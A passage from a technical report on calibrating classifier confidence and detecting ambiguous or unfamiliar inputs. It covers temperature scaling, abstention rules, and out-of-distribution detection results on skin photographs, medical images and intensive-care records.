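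The two figures use different versions of kappa, so we can compare them only roughly. But if the difficult images simply fitted two diagnoses, we would expect the doctors to disagree with each other about as much as with the labels. Some of the growths may instead look like a different disease from the one the patient has, or be mislabelled. The doctors also had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because the photographs were blurred or otherwise of low quality.

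### Measuring and correcting overconfidence

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, calculate the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 answers at 70%, of which 28 are right. The gaps are 5 and 0 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3 percentage points.

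In 2017, Guo and colleagues showed that accurate modern networks were systematically overconfident, as Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, is still a standard one. It divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before softmax. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples kept out of training. A temperature of 2 turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the confidence from 66.5% to 50.6%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

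Overconfidence is less universal than the 2017 result suggested. Tao and colleagues cite a later finding by Minderer and colleagues that vision transformers are better calibrated than older convolutional networks. Temperature scaling also works very well on familiar images with official labels. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues measured an ECE after temperature scaling of 0.85% for a CIFAR-10 network with 96% accuracy and 4.6% for a CIFAR-100 network with 80% accuracy.

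However, a classifier can have a low ECE against majority labels and still be overconfident on ambiguous inputs. Tao and colleagues show this with an artificial dataset of three clusters. The two outer clusters are unambiguous. In the middle one, 70% of people would choose one class and 30% another, but every training label is the majority choice. Temperature scaling gave T = 0.62, which raises confidence. For example, a two-class answer at 90% would go up to 97%. ECE fell from 3.3% to 1.1% against majority labels, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% against labels drawn from people's actual answers.

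The same bias appears with real labels, but there it makes the correction too weak instead of reversing it. For a CIFAR-10H network, fitting the temperature to majority labels gave 2.03, while fitting it to the full spread of human answers gave 3.18. For two classes with a logit gap of 4, those temperatures give 88% and 78% confidence, respectively.

More flexible corrections don't help if they are fitted to the same majority labels. In tests by Tao and colleagues, a correction that can adjust every class separately did consistently worse than temperature scaling when it was fitted to those labels. When they fitted a correction of this kind to the full spread of answers, it reduced the ECE by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Fitting a temperature to one randomly drawn answer per example worked as well as fitting it to all the answers, much as in the training experiment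 by Peterson and colleagues. Two of the four benchmarks, both of skin images, used simulated disagreement based on which conditions dermatologists tend to confuse, so they are weaker evidence than the other two.

Classifiers can be overconfident even when they return several classes instead of one. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023), lists of skin conditions were supposed to include an expert's diagnosis 72% of the time. When majority labels determined how long the lists were, the lists fell short of that target by 10% on average.

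### What temperature scaling cannot do

Even the best temperature is applied equally to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For example, the patient model from earlier produced logits of 0 for healthy, −21.85 for diabetes and 14.175 for anorexia when given the healthy six-year-old. The table shows what happens at higher temperatures.

| Patient | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy child, age 6, 20 kg | Anorexia, 99.9999% | Anorexia, 99.9% | Anorexia, 90% |
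| Typical healthy adult, age 40, 70 kg | Healthy, 98% | Healthy, 84% | Healthy, 51% |
| Ambiguous adult, age 47.5, 82.5 kg | 50–50 | 50–50 | 46–46 |

Halving the logits barely lowers the child's score, but it makes the model noticeably underconfident about typical adults. A temperature high enough to lower the child's score to 90% also lowers the typical healthy adult's score to 51%. The original model was already perfectly calibrated on the adults it was built for, so a developer who fitted a temperature to those adults would choose T = 1, which would leave the child's score unchanged.

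Mukhoti and colleagues found a similar case in a real network. Their ImageNet network had an ECE of only 2.1% on familiar photographs. But when they used the spread of its softmax outputs to separate those photographs from ImageNet-O, a difficult collection of unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 50.7%, barely better than chance.

### When should a model abstain?

If the probabilities are right, a simple calculation tells a model when to abstain. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs 0.1, perhaps because a doctor has to spend time on the case. If the most likely class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Answering is therefore cheaper than abstaining only when

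1 − p < 0.1, or p > 0.9

This is Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the penalty for abstaining. For the record with seven diabetes labels and three healthy ones, answering "diabetes" would incur an average penalty of 0.3, so the model should pass the record to a doctor.

When some mistakes are worse than others, a model deciding whether to answer should consider how bad each mistake would be as well as how confident it is. Suppose the penalty for missing a melanoma is 10. Calling a growth harmless when there is a 5% chance of melanoma then has an average penalty of 0.5. If the penalty for abstaining is smaller than that, the model should abstain even though it is 95% confident.

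For ambiguous inputs, no rule can do better than this one without more information about the patient. But the rule depends on p being correct. A model calibrated on majority labels might assign 97% to a case on which 30% of experts disagree, and under the rule it would then answer.

For unfamiliar inputs, p may be meaningless. In the child's case, the rule estimates the loss from answering "anorexia" at about 0.000001, when the actual loss is 1. The rule uses only P(class given input), and the rarity of the record cancels out when that probability is calculated.

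In theory, we can extend the rule. Let u be the probability that a record came from a group outside the training data for which none of the model's answers would be right. The chance that the model is right is then (1 − u)p, and it should answer only if

(1 − u)p > 0.9

With p close to 100%, the model should abstain whenever u is above 10%. In the earlier example, when healthy children made up 1% of the patients, they made up about 65% of people with the six-year-old's record. If a model trained only on adults answered "anorexia" for these people, it would be right about 35% of the time, well below the required 90%. But a detector trained only on adults can't provide these percentages.

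### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing

Mukhoti and colleagues built a dataset to test whether a network can tell ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from that list. They mixed the lists for two handwritten digits and used the network to turn the mixture into an image that looks partly like each digit.

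They then labelled these images using a group of digit classifiers. If the group gave an image a 60% probability of being a 4 and 40% of being a 9, they drew its labels at random in those proportions. They also removed junk images on which the classifiers disagreed with one another. The resulting dataset, Ambiguous-MNIST, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Dirty-MNIST combines it with an equal number of ordinary digits.

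The researchers trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST and used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, as unfamiliar inputs. They compared two scores. The first is the entropy of the softmax outputs, −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K), which is zero when one class gets 100% of the probability and highest when all classes get the same probability. The second is a density score, computed by fitting a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class's features, much like the Mahalanobis distance in the previous section.

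| Network | ECE on Dirty-MNIST | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 2.2% | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 2.1% | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 2.3% | 83.0% | 99.9% |

All three networks were well calibrated on the mixture of clear and ambiguous digits, so training on single labels drawn at random had worked. But entropy detected clothing only moderately well, because many clothing pictures had the same entropy as ambiguous digits. In the third network, feature density detected almost all the clothing, but it couldn't separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, since both were familiar.

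The density score did worse in the other two networks because of feature collapse, the kind of overlap that hid dogs among cats in the earlier test. The third network has two safeguards against this. Residual connections carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, which helps preserve differences between images. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can magnify small differences.

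Mukhoti and colleagues recommend checking the density before the entropy. If the density is low, the model flags the input as unfamiliar and ignores the softmax output. If the density is high, the model treats the input as ambiguous when the entropy is high and clear when the entropy is low. This order fixes the main fault in Chow's rule, because the model never applies the confidence threshold to an input that fails the density check.

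The split also helps when choosing new examples to label. In another experiment, training started with 20 labelled digits, and five more images at a time were chosen for labelling from a pool with 60 ambiguous images for every clear one. When images were chosen for low feature density, the network reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels. When they were chosen for high entropy, accuracy never got much above 50%, because training on ambiguous images does little to help a network classify clear ones.

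The AUROC of 99.9% overstates how well feature density will work elsewhere. Clothing looks very different from digits, and the ambiguity of the images was determined by classifiers rather than people. For a CIFAR-10 network shown CIFAR-100 photographs, feature density raised the AUROC only from 89.4% to 91.3%. On ImageNet-O, its AUROC was 59.4%, compared with 50.7% for entropy. When the density check fails, the model falls back on its softmax output.

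### Can the two uncertainties be separated?

Many researchers try to split a model's uncertainty into a data part and a model part with a single formula. They train several networks on the same data, or sample several plausible sets of weights, and compare the predictions:

- total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction
- data uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual predictions
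- model uncertainty is the total minus the data part, and it measures how much the networks disagree

Here is what the formula gives for two classes, A and B, in four made-up cases.

| Input | Networks' probability of A | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | All 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, networks disagree | Half 99.9%, half 0.1% | 0.693 | 0.008 | 0.685 |
| Unfamiliar, networks agree | All 99.9% | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0 |
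| Unfamiliar, networks all unsure | All 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The formula works as intended in the first two cases. In the second, any one of the networks would look certain on its own, which is why a single network isn't enough. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have similar total uncertainty but the networks disagree much more on one of them, at least one network will be more certain about that input than about the other.

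In the third case, all the networks extrapolate the same way, so the formula gives almost no uncertainty of either kind. Several copies of the patient model, each fitted to a different sample of adults, would probably all classify the child as anorexic. Mukhoti and colleagues mention the same weakness on a simple two-dimensional dataset, where separately trained networks tend to generalise alike. In the fourth case, the formula gives an unfamiliar input the high data uncertainty of an ambiguous one. With two classes, total uncertainty can't exceed 0.693, so an input with the highest possible data uncertainty always gets a model uncertainty of zero.

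Defenders of the split say it is useful in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) calls it crucial for deciding whether to collect more data. There is also evidence that the two parts behave as they should. When Mukhoti and colleagues increased the training set from a tenth of CIFAR-10 to all of it, the average disagreement between networks fell from 0.457 to 0.048, while the average softmax entropy fell only from 0.32 to 0.27. However, those figures are for familiar test images, for which the networks had relevant training data.

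The choice of method also matters. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares several on a two-class problem in which the classes partly overlap and a square region has no training data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but careful way of sampling plausible weights, most clearly distinguished the overlap from the lack of data. Another method showed data uncertainty inside the empty square, although the uncertainty there came from missing training data.

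Critics object to the formula, the definitions or both. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) uses the entropy formula but acknowledges criticism that the formula violates some basic axioms. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) describes a different split, based on how much predictions vary between training sets, and notes that others are possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* and Young, discussed at the start of the report, object to the definitions.

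Part of the disagreement is about whether every input has true class probabilities. *JUCAL* defines model uncertainty as ignorance of those probabilities, so someone who knew that an input had a 50–50 chance of belonging to either of two classes would have no model uncertainty about it. This definition assumes that true probabilities exist for every input. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that P(class given input) is undefined for an input that the training distribution never produces. On this view, there is no correct data uncertainty for a picture of a shirt given to a digit classifier.

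A clinic can treat ambiguous and unfamiliar cases differently even though, as critics rightly note, no formula has produced well-defined measures of both ambiguity and unfamiliarity for every input. It can first check whether a patient's record resembles the training data, and measure the record's ambiguity only if it does. The first check is still the harder one because it depends on the same imperfect detectors discussed earlier.

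## Skin photographs of diseases missing from training

A skin classifier often encounters diseases for which it has no class. The photographs may look ordinary, with the same lighting and kind of camera as the training photographs. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested whether a network can recognise such cases as unfamiliar, using 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Each case has up to six photographs, which medical assistants took with consumer cameras, and a diagnosis based on the opinions of several dermatologists. They removed cases with more than one condition or more than one leading diagnosis, so the test leaves out much of the ambiguity found in real clinics.

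### Rare one by one, common together

Only 26 conditions had at least 100 cases. The other 199 averaged about 16 cases, and some had only one, which is far too few for a network to learn the disease. But together they made up 3,130 cases, or 22% of the total. A classifier with classes for only the 26 common conditions would misdiagnose all of those patients unless it abstained.

To test the network on unseen diseases, not just unseen patients, Roy and colleagues divided the rare conditions into three groups that shared no diseases. They used 68 conditions (1,111 cases) in training as examples of "unknown", 66 to choose the settings, and the remaining 65 (937 cases) for the final test. A real clinic would also see some of the 68 rare diseases used in training, so the test may be harder than actual use. The common and rare cases came from the same collection, so a detector could not easily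 do well by recognising a different camera.

### Several classes for "unknown"

The simplest way to use the rare training cases is to put them all in one "unknown" class, but that class would have to cover conditions that look nothing like each other. Roy and colleagues instead gave each of the 68 rare conditions its own class, for a total of 94. The probability that a case is unknown is the sum over the rare classes:

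P(unknown) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆₈

Suppose the network is given a photograph of a disease that is in none of the 94 classes. It might assign 22% to eczema, 18% to the other common conditions combined, and 60% to the rare conditions combined, with no rare condition above 5%. Eczema is the most likely single class, but P(unknown), the total for the rare conditions, is 60%. This total can be high even if the network doesn't match the new disease to any particular rare one.

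Their training method, hierarchical outlier detection (HOD), encourages this by adding a second term to the loss:

loss = −log P(correct condition) − λ log P(correct group)

The two groups are "common" and "rare", and λ is the weight on the second term. If the network gives the correct rare condition a probability of 5%, the first term is 3.00 however the network divides the other 95%. Before multiplying by λ, the second term is 0.51 if the rare group gets 60% in total and 1.61 if it gets only 20%. Training therefore pushes the network to put the leftover probability on other rare conditions.

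The table gives the AUROC for telling the 65 unseen conditions from the common ones, and the accuracy on common conditions.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Softmax confidence | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| One "unknown" class | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| 68 "unknown" classes, λ = 0 | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| HOD, λ = 0.1 | 79.4% | 74.0% |
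| HOD, λ = 1 | 71.3% | 50.5% |
| Five HOD networks averaged | 83.0% | 76.3% |

Most of the gain over a single "unknown" class came from splitting that class into several. The second loss term added about one more point of AUROC, but with λ = 1 it made the results much worse, because the network learned to separate the two groups at the expense of telling diseases apart. For the last row, a search program picked five networks from a pool of 40. Three had first learned from a very large collection of everyday photographs, and the other two from unlabelled skin photographs.

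Training on more kinds of rare disease also raised the AUROC, though the gains shrank. The AUROC was 73.1% with 17 rare conditions, 77.4% with 34 and 79.4% with all 68.

Even the averaged networks made enough mistakes to be a problem in a clinic. Roy and colleagues report a false positive rate of 61.4% at a true positive rate of 95%, but don't specify which group counts as positive. Either the system accepts 61% of cases of unseen diseases when it accepts 95% of common cases, or it flags 61% of common cases when it catches 95% of cases of unseen diseases.

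Later results on other skin collections don't suggest that the problem has gone away. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an AUROC of 73.3% and an FPR95 of 74.5% on the skin benchmark Skin40, using a model that combines images with text.

### Weighing a missed disease against a needless referral

To choose a threshold for P(unknown), Roy and colleagues gave each kind of mistake a penalty. A wrong diagnosis has a penalty of 1, whether the patient has a common condition or an unseen one. Abstaining on a common condition has a penalty of 0.5, because the patient has to seek further advice unnecessarily. Correct diagnoses and abstentions on unseen conditions have no penalty.

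These penalties imply a rule for each case. Let u be the probability that the condition is unseen, and p the probability that the diagnosis is right if the condition is a common one. The average costs are

answering: 1 − (1 − u)p

abstaining: 0.5(1 − u)

Answering has a lower expected loss than abstaining when (1 − u)(p + 0.5) is greater than 1. The averaged networks have an accuracy p of 76.3%, so the model should abstain whenever u is above about 21%. Even if it never confused two common conditions, it should abstain when u is above a third.

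In the test, the averaged networks had a lower penalty than an earlier type of system at every threshold. Their penalty was lowest when they caught 92% of the unseen conditions. But that 92% partly reflects the test set, in which 44% of cases had unseen conditions, about twice the share in the full collection. The average penalties per case below are based on the penalty values and the 76.3% accuracy.

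| Policy | 44% unseen | 20% unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose every case | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Abstain on every case | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Abstain on exactly the unseen conditions | 0.13 | 0.19 |

In the test set, the total penalty for abstaining on every patient is half that for diagnosing every patient, so a cautious threshold does well. If unseen conditions made up 20% of cases, the two penalties would be about equal, and the best threshold would probably catch fewer unseen conditions to avoid needless referrals.

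Roy and colleagues call the penalties rough approximations, which a dermatologist checked. A later article, *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy and Ren, 2022), describes them as estimates of the effect on users' trust. The penalties don't distinguish a missed cancer from a missed harmless rash. The detector did better on diseases that can kill or cause permanent harm if untreated, with an AUROC of 89.2%, but the test had only 64 such cases. Its AUROC of 94.3% for people with the darkest skin is even less certain, since it comes from 28 cases of common diseases and 18 of unseen ones.

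All of these results come from stored cases. No doctor or patient used the system, so we can't tell from the study how many referrals it would have caused or how many harmful mistakes it would have prevented.

### Rankings from everyday photographs do not carry over

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doing well on ImageNet is a good basis for a hospital's choice of detector. It compared 24 detectors that work on already trained networks, using 14 datasets in three groups. None of the datasets contains skin photographs.

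| Familiar images | What the classifier identifies | New imaging conditions | Near-OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on tissue slides | Dividing cells, lookalikes or neither | Other scanners | Other cancer types, some from dogs |
| Gallbladder operations | The surgical instrument | Smoke | Instruments in other operations |
| Brain MRI scans | Healthy or Alzheimer's | Another scanner or type of MRI | Strokes, tumours and CT scans |

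Each group also had far-OOD images, such as heart scans for the brain classifier. The next table gives the AUROC on near-OOD images, followed by the average FPR95. The ViM detector combines features with logits.

| Detector | Cells | Surgery | Brain | Average | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% | 12% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 49% |
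| Mahalanobis, second-to-last layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% | 51% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% | 63% |
| Softmax confidence | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 92% |
| Energy score | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 92% |

Feature-based detectors did best here, while detectors that use logits or softmax outputs did better on ImageNet. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may make the features of familiar images cluster more tightly. They leave testing this explanation to future research.

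Detectors that use a network's features aren't always better for medical images either. On the skin photographs, the Mahalanobis distance, which uses features, did worse than softmax confidence. Roy and colleagues think this is because the method requires estimating over 260,000 numbers to describe the spread of 512 features, and some conditions had too few cases for that. A hospital therefore needs to test detectors on its own kind of image.

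In the surgery group, softmax confidence failed because it was higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. When the network identified an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic surgery on pigs. Many of the robotic instruments had features close to those of graspers, and the network seemed to label instruments as graspers when they didn't clearly fit any other class.

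The best detector's 96.1% also overstates how well it detects new diseases. The method combines distances from every layer of the network, and early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, which change with the scanner. When the main change was the scanner, its AUROC was 99.2%. It also separated familiar cells from cells of another species and cancer type almost perfectly, but the scanner and laboratory had changed too. It did much worse on a different human cancer when the scanner and laboratory were the same. A hospital that relied on it could get an alarm for nearly every image from a new scanner and still miss new diseases in images from the old one.

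The method also had the advantage of using both familiar and unfamiliar images to set the weight of each layer.

### Why black ink can be harder to detect than red ink

The best detector also had trouble with smoke in the surgery images, with an AUROC of 65% for medium and heavy smoke together. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that medium smoke was often away from the instruments, so representing it in the features would have done little to help a network identify instruments. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of whether a detector is more likely to notice something unusual when that thing looks like the part of the image the classifier uses. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often missed a person in a black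 gorilla suit.

The researchers trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin growths, using 25,266 photographs without pen marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on photographs with ink marks or colour charts, sorted by the colour of the ink or chart. Red, orange and yellow are close to the average colour of the growths, while black, green, blue and purple are further from it. In total, they labelled 11,355 images for seven benchmarks, which also included chest X-rays and factory products.

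| Detector | Red ink | Other ink | Charts of similar colours | Charts of other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.7% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |

Across the skin benchmarks, detectors that use features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC on the dissimilar colours, while those that use the network's final layers lost 1.5.

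This could happen with a photograph of a reddish-brown mole that has a line of black ink beside it. Suppose one feature mainly reflects how dark the image is and has a standard deviation of 10, because skin and moles vary a lot in darkness. The black line shifts this feature by 20, which adds (20/10)² = 4 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. A red line in the same place shifts another feature by 3, but that feature has a standard deviation of 1, so the red line adds (3/1)² = 9. The photograph with the black line therefore scores as more familiar, even though the black line changes the features more.

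These numbers are made up, but Anthony and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network. The directions in which features varied most among training images also tended to be most sensitive to the colour of the marks, with a correlation of 0.47. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions shrank the gap between colours for several detectors, though not for all. Randomly changing the colours of training images was less reliable, and strong changes cut the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

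The largest differences in the table come from only 22 photographs with red ink alone, compared with 2,342 for the other inks. The colour charts are a better sample, with over 900 photographs in each group, and there the Mahalanobis distance lost only 1.3 points. The researchers also chose the best settings for each type of mark separately, which a clinic couldn't do for marks it hadn't seen yet. With some settings, red ink was no easier to detect than black or purple.

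Two experiments make it less likely that the effect is peculiar to this image collection. When the researchers digitally recoloured the charts, the Mahalanobis distance again did better on colours that resembled skin growths. They also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The heart appears bright in these images, and bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When the researchers trained new networks on the same images with the heart darkened, dark squares became easier to detect. The squares were the same in both tests, so the difference came from what the networks had learned.

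### New disease, new camera or pen mark?

A clinic can't tell from a detector's alarm what is unusual about a photograph, and the right response depends on that. Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of change. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, such as a new disease. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but P(class given input) stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, imaging procedures and patient populations as common causes of covariate shift.

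A model should always abstain when it sees a disease that was missing from its training, because every diagnosis it can give is wrong. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that the ISIC 2019 challenge, a contest in classifying magnified skin images, had 8,238 test images, of which 2,047 belonged to an "unknown" class that was absent from training. A model that never abstains can classify at most about 75% of the full set correctly. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* excluded the unknown images because its model was built for the other eight classes, so its results on that set don't show what the model does with a new disease.

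With a new camera, the correct diagnosis is still one of the model's classes, though the model may miss it. Some researchers argue that a model should learn to handle all such changes and that detectors should flag only new classes. Gutbrod and colleagues reply that medical training data is often too limited for this, so detecting the change can be more useful. But a clinic already knows when it has bought a new camera, so it can have the model abstain on the new photographs until doctors have checked its accuracy on a sample. If the model is still accurate, further alarms about the camera are false, and developers should adjust the detector to accept the new images.

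Pen marks and other artefacts are harder to handle because image metadata doesn't record them, as Anthony and colleagues point out. The skin classifier's accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on photographs with purple ink than on familiar ones, and 9 points lower with black ink. Anthony and colleagues argue that a model should abstain when an artefact hides or distorts what it needs for a diagnosis, even if its answer happens to be right. If ink covers a mole, the photograph no longer contains enough information for a diagnosis. P(class given input) has also changed, so this isn't strictly a covariate shift. A small mark in the corner shouldn't trigger abstention if tests show that it doesn't affect accuracy.

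The evidence on artefacts is closer to clinical use than most, because people made the ink marks and placed the colour charts while photographing real patients. But the researchers tested the detectors on stored images. Gutbrod and colleagues also cite an earlier contest on brain and abdominal scans, in which no method was reliable enough for immediate clinical use. None of these studies measured what happens to patients when a detector makes a model abstain.

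The designers of such a trial would also have to decide how to respond to an alarm. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that the risks and the right response can differ even between changes of the same type. A patient with a disease missing from the training data needs a dermatologist, but a patient whose mole is under a pen mark may only need the ink wiped off and another photograph.

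## Hospital records from patients unlike those in training

Papernot's model of diabetes and anorexia is hypothetical, but researchers have tested real models on similar tables. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained classifiers to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They left certain kinds of patient out of the training data, then checked whether the classifiers were less certain about those patients than about familiar ones.

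### Patient groups left out of training

The records came from the MIMIC-III database, which covers one hospital in Boston, and the eICU database, which covers many hospitals across the United States. The researchers used 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU, and the patient died in about 13% of the stays in each. Each record had 14 measurements from the first 48 hours, such as heart rate, temperature and blood glucose. The researchers calculated six statistics for each measurement over seven stretches of time, which gave 14 × 6 × 7 = 588 fields.

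For patients like those in training, most of the models had an AUROC of about 84% for predicting death. AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

With advice from medical professionals, Ulmer and colleagues chose patient groups that a hospital might encounter for the first time. The groups included newborns, elective and emergency admissions, men, women, Black and white patients, and people with kidney failure, epilepsy or thyroid disorders. The researchers estimated uncertainty with methods including softmax confidence, temperature scaling, dropout (switching off random units and repeating the prediction), a Bayesian network and three kinds of ensemble (groups of networks that make predictions together). For comparison, they also tried two simple models of how common a record is.

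None of the methods, including the two density models, could detect any group except newborns. The table shows some of the MIMIC-III groups. The last column gives the AUROC for predicting death in each group, using an ordinary ensemble trained without patients from that group.

| Group left out | Share of the data | Fields that differ significantly | AUROC for predicting death |
|---|---|---|---|
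| Newborns | 15% | 70% | 36% |
| Elective admissions | 13% | 64% | 88% |
| Emergency admissions | 87% | 59% | 74% |
| Kidney failure | 20% | 57% | 78% |
| Black patients | 10% | 51% | 85% |
| Thyroid disorders | 8% | 39% | 81% |

The ensemble did worse than guessing on newborns, so a warning would have been very useful there. It ranked elective patients better than it ranked patients in general, so a warning about them might have sent many good predictions to a doctor unnecessarily. Emergency patients are the worrying case, because the predictions got worse and the uncertainty methods barely detected the difference. The predictions may have worsened partly because the models had far fewer examples to learn from, since leaving out emergency patients removes 87% of the data.

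The third column makes the groups look more distinct than they are, because with thousands of patients a statistical test can detect very small differences. If a field's average differs by a tenth of a standard deviation between a group of 2,000 and a group of 12,000, the difference is highly significant, but a detector using that field would have an AUROC of only 53%. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted the eICU records, elective patients were scattered among the others, which helps explain why even the density models missed them.

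### Why an ensemble can agree where it has no data

The researchers also corrupted the records by multiplying a randomly chosen field by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. For most of the methods, uncertainty fell as the values became more absurd, when it should have risen, and the AUROC for detecting the corrupted records dropped well below 50%.

Ordinary ensembles failed too. Networks that learn from the same data may extrapolate in similar ways. For example, if five networks predict death from one field, and their logit gaps in favour of death rise by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for each standard deviation above average, all five become more confident of death as the value rises.

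| Standard deviations above average | Lowest probability of death | Highest probability of death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 3 | 92% | 97% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 99.999% |

The networks have different slopes, so their logits move further apart as a record becomes more extreme. But softmax turns any large gap between the classes' logits into a probability near 100%, so the networks' probabilities converge. Any uncertainty measure based on disagreement between those probabilities is therefore lowest for the most extreme record.

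If the fifth network's logit gap fell by 0.5 per standard deviation instead, it would give a probability of 0.7% at ten standard deviations, while the other four gave nearly 100%. The average would be 80%, even at a thousand standard deviations. That average reflects some doubt, but the amount would depend on how the networks had split, not on how strange the record was.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove that this levelling off is general. If one field grows without limit while the others stay fixed, the input ends up in a single linear piece of each ReLU network in the ensemble, and each network's class probabilities approach fixed values. So do the softmax confidence, the variance between networks, the entropy and the part of the entropy due to model uncertainty. Hein and colleagues' theorem scales the whole input, whereas this one changes a single field, which is closer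 to a typing error in a medical record.

The proof requires every logit in that last piece to depend on the growing field. It doesn't apply to yes-or-no fields or diagnosis codes, which can't grow. It also shows only that the uncertainty eventually stops changing with distance, not that it will be low.

One type of ensemble, the anchored ensemble, did comparatively well on the corrupted records. Its training penalises each network for moving away from its own randomly chosen weights, which keeps the networks different from each other. The Bayesian network also did well, but its AUROC for predicting death was only 63%, and Ulmer and colleagues think its predictions disagreed with each other because it hadn't learned the task properly. Neither method was reliable on the patient groups. The theorem can't fully explain those failures, because the patients had ordinary values and many resembled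 patients in the training data.

### Another database is easier to detect than another kind of patient

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated the exercise with 24 detectors. They again predicted death in hospital, using eICU and MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. In one test, they trained on one database and treated patients from the other as unfamiliar. In another, they split a single database by age, ethnicity or the unit that first treated the patient. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar patients.

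| Detector | Trained on eICU, shown MIMIC-IV | Trained on MIMIC-IV, shown eICU | eICU, other ethnicities | eICU, aged 70 or under | MIMIC-IV, other first units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 96.5% | 99.8% | 55.1% | 50.0% | 79.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | 96.9% | 99.7% | 58.4% | 51.6% | 74.0% |
| Softmax confidence, plain network | 51.2% | 13.4% | 47.1% | 46.3% | 66.0% |
| Softmax confidence, transformer | 74.3% | 66.1% | 48.4% | 48.1% | 77.6% |

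The autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild the records of familiar patients, so a large error in rebuilding a record suggests that the patient is unfamiliar. The autoencoder and the Mahalanobis distance both detected patients from the other database almost perfectly, but neither did much better than guessing when the unfamiliar patients differed in age or ethnicity.

The 13.4% means that a plain network trained on MIMIC-IV was usually more confident about patients from eICU than about patients from MIMIC-IV. The transformer, a network design that weighs the fields of a record against each other, did not give such extreme results. But in a small artificial example, its confidence still rose in some directions away from the data.

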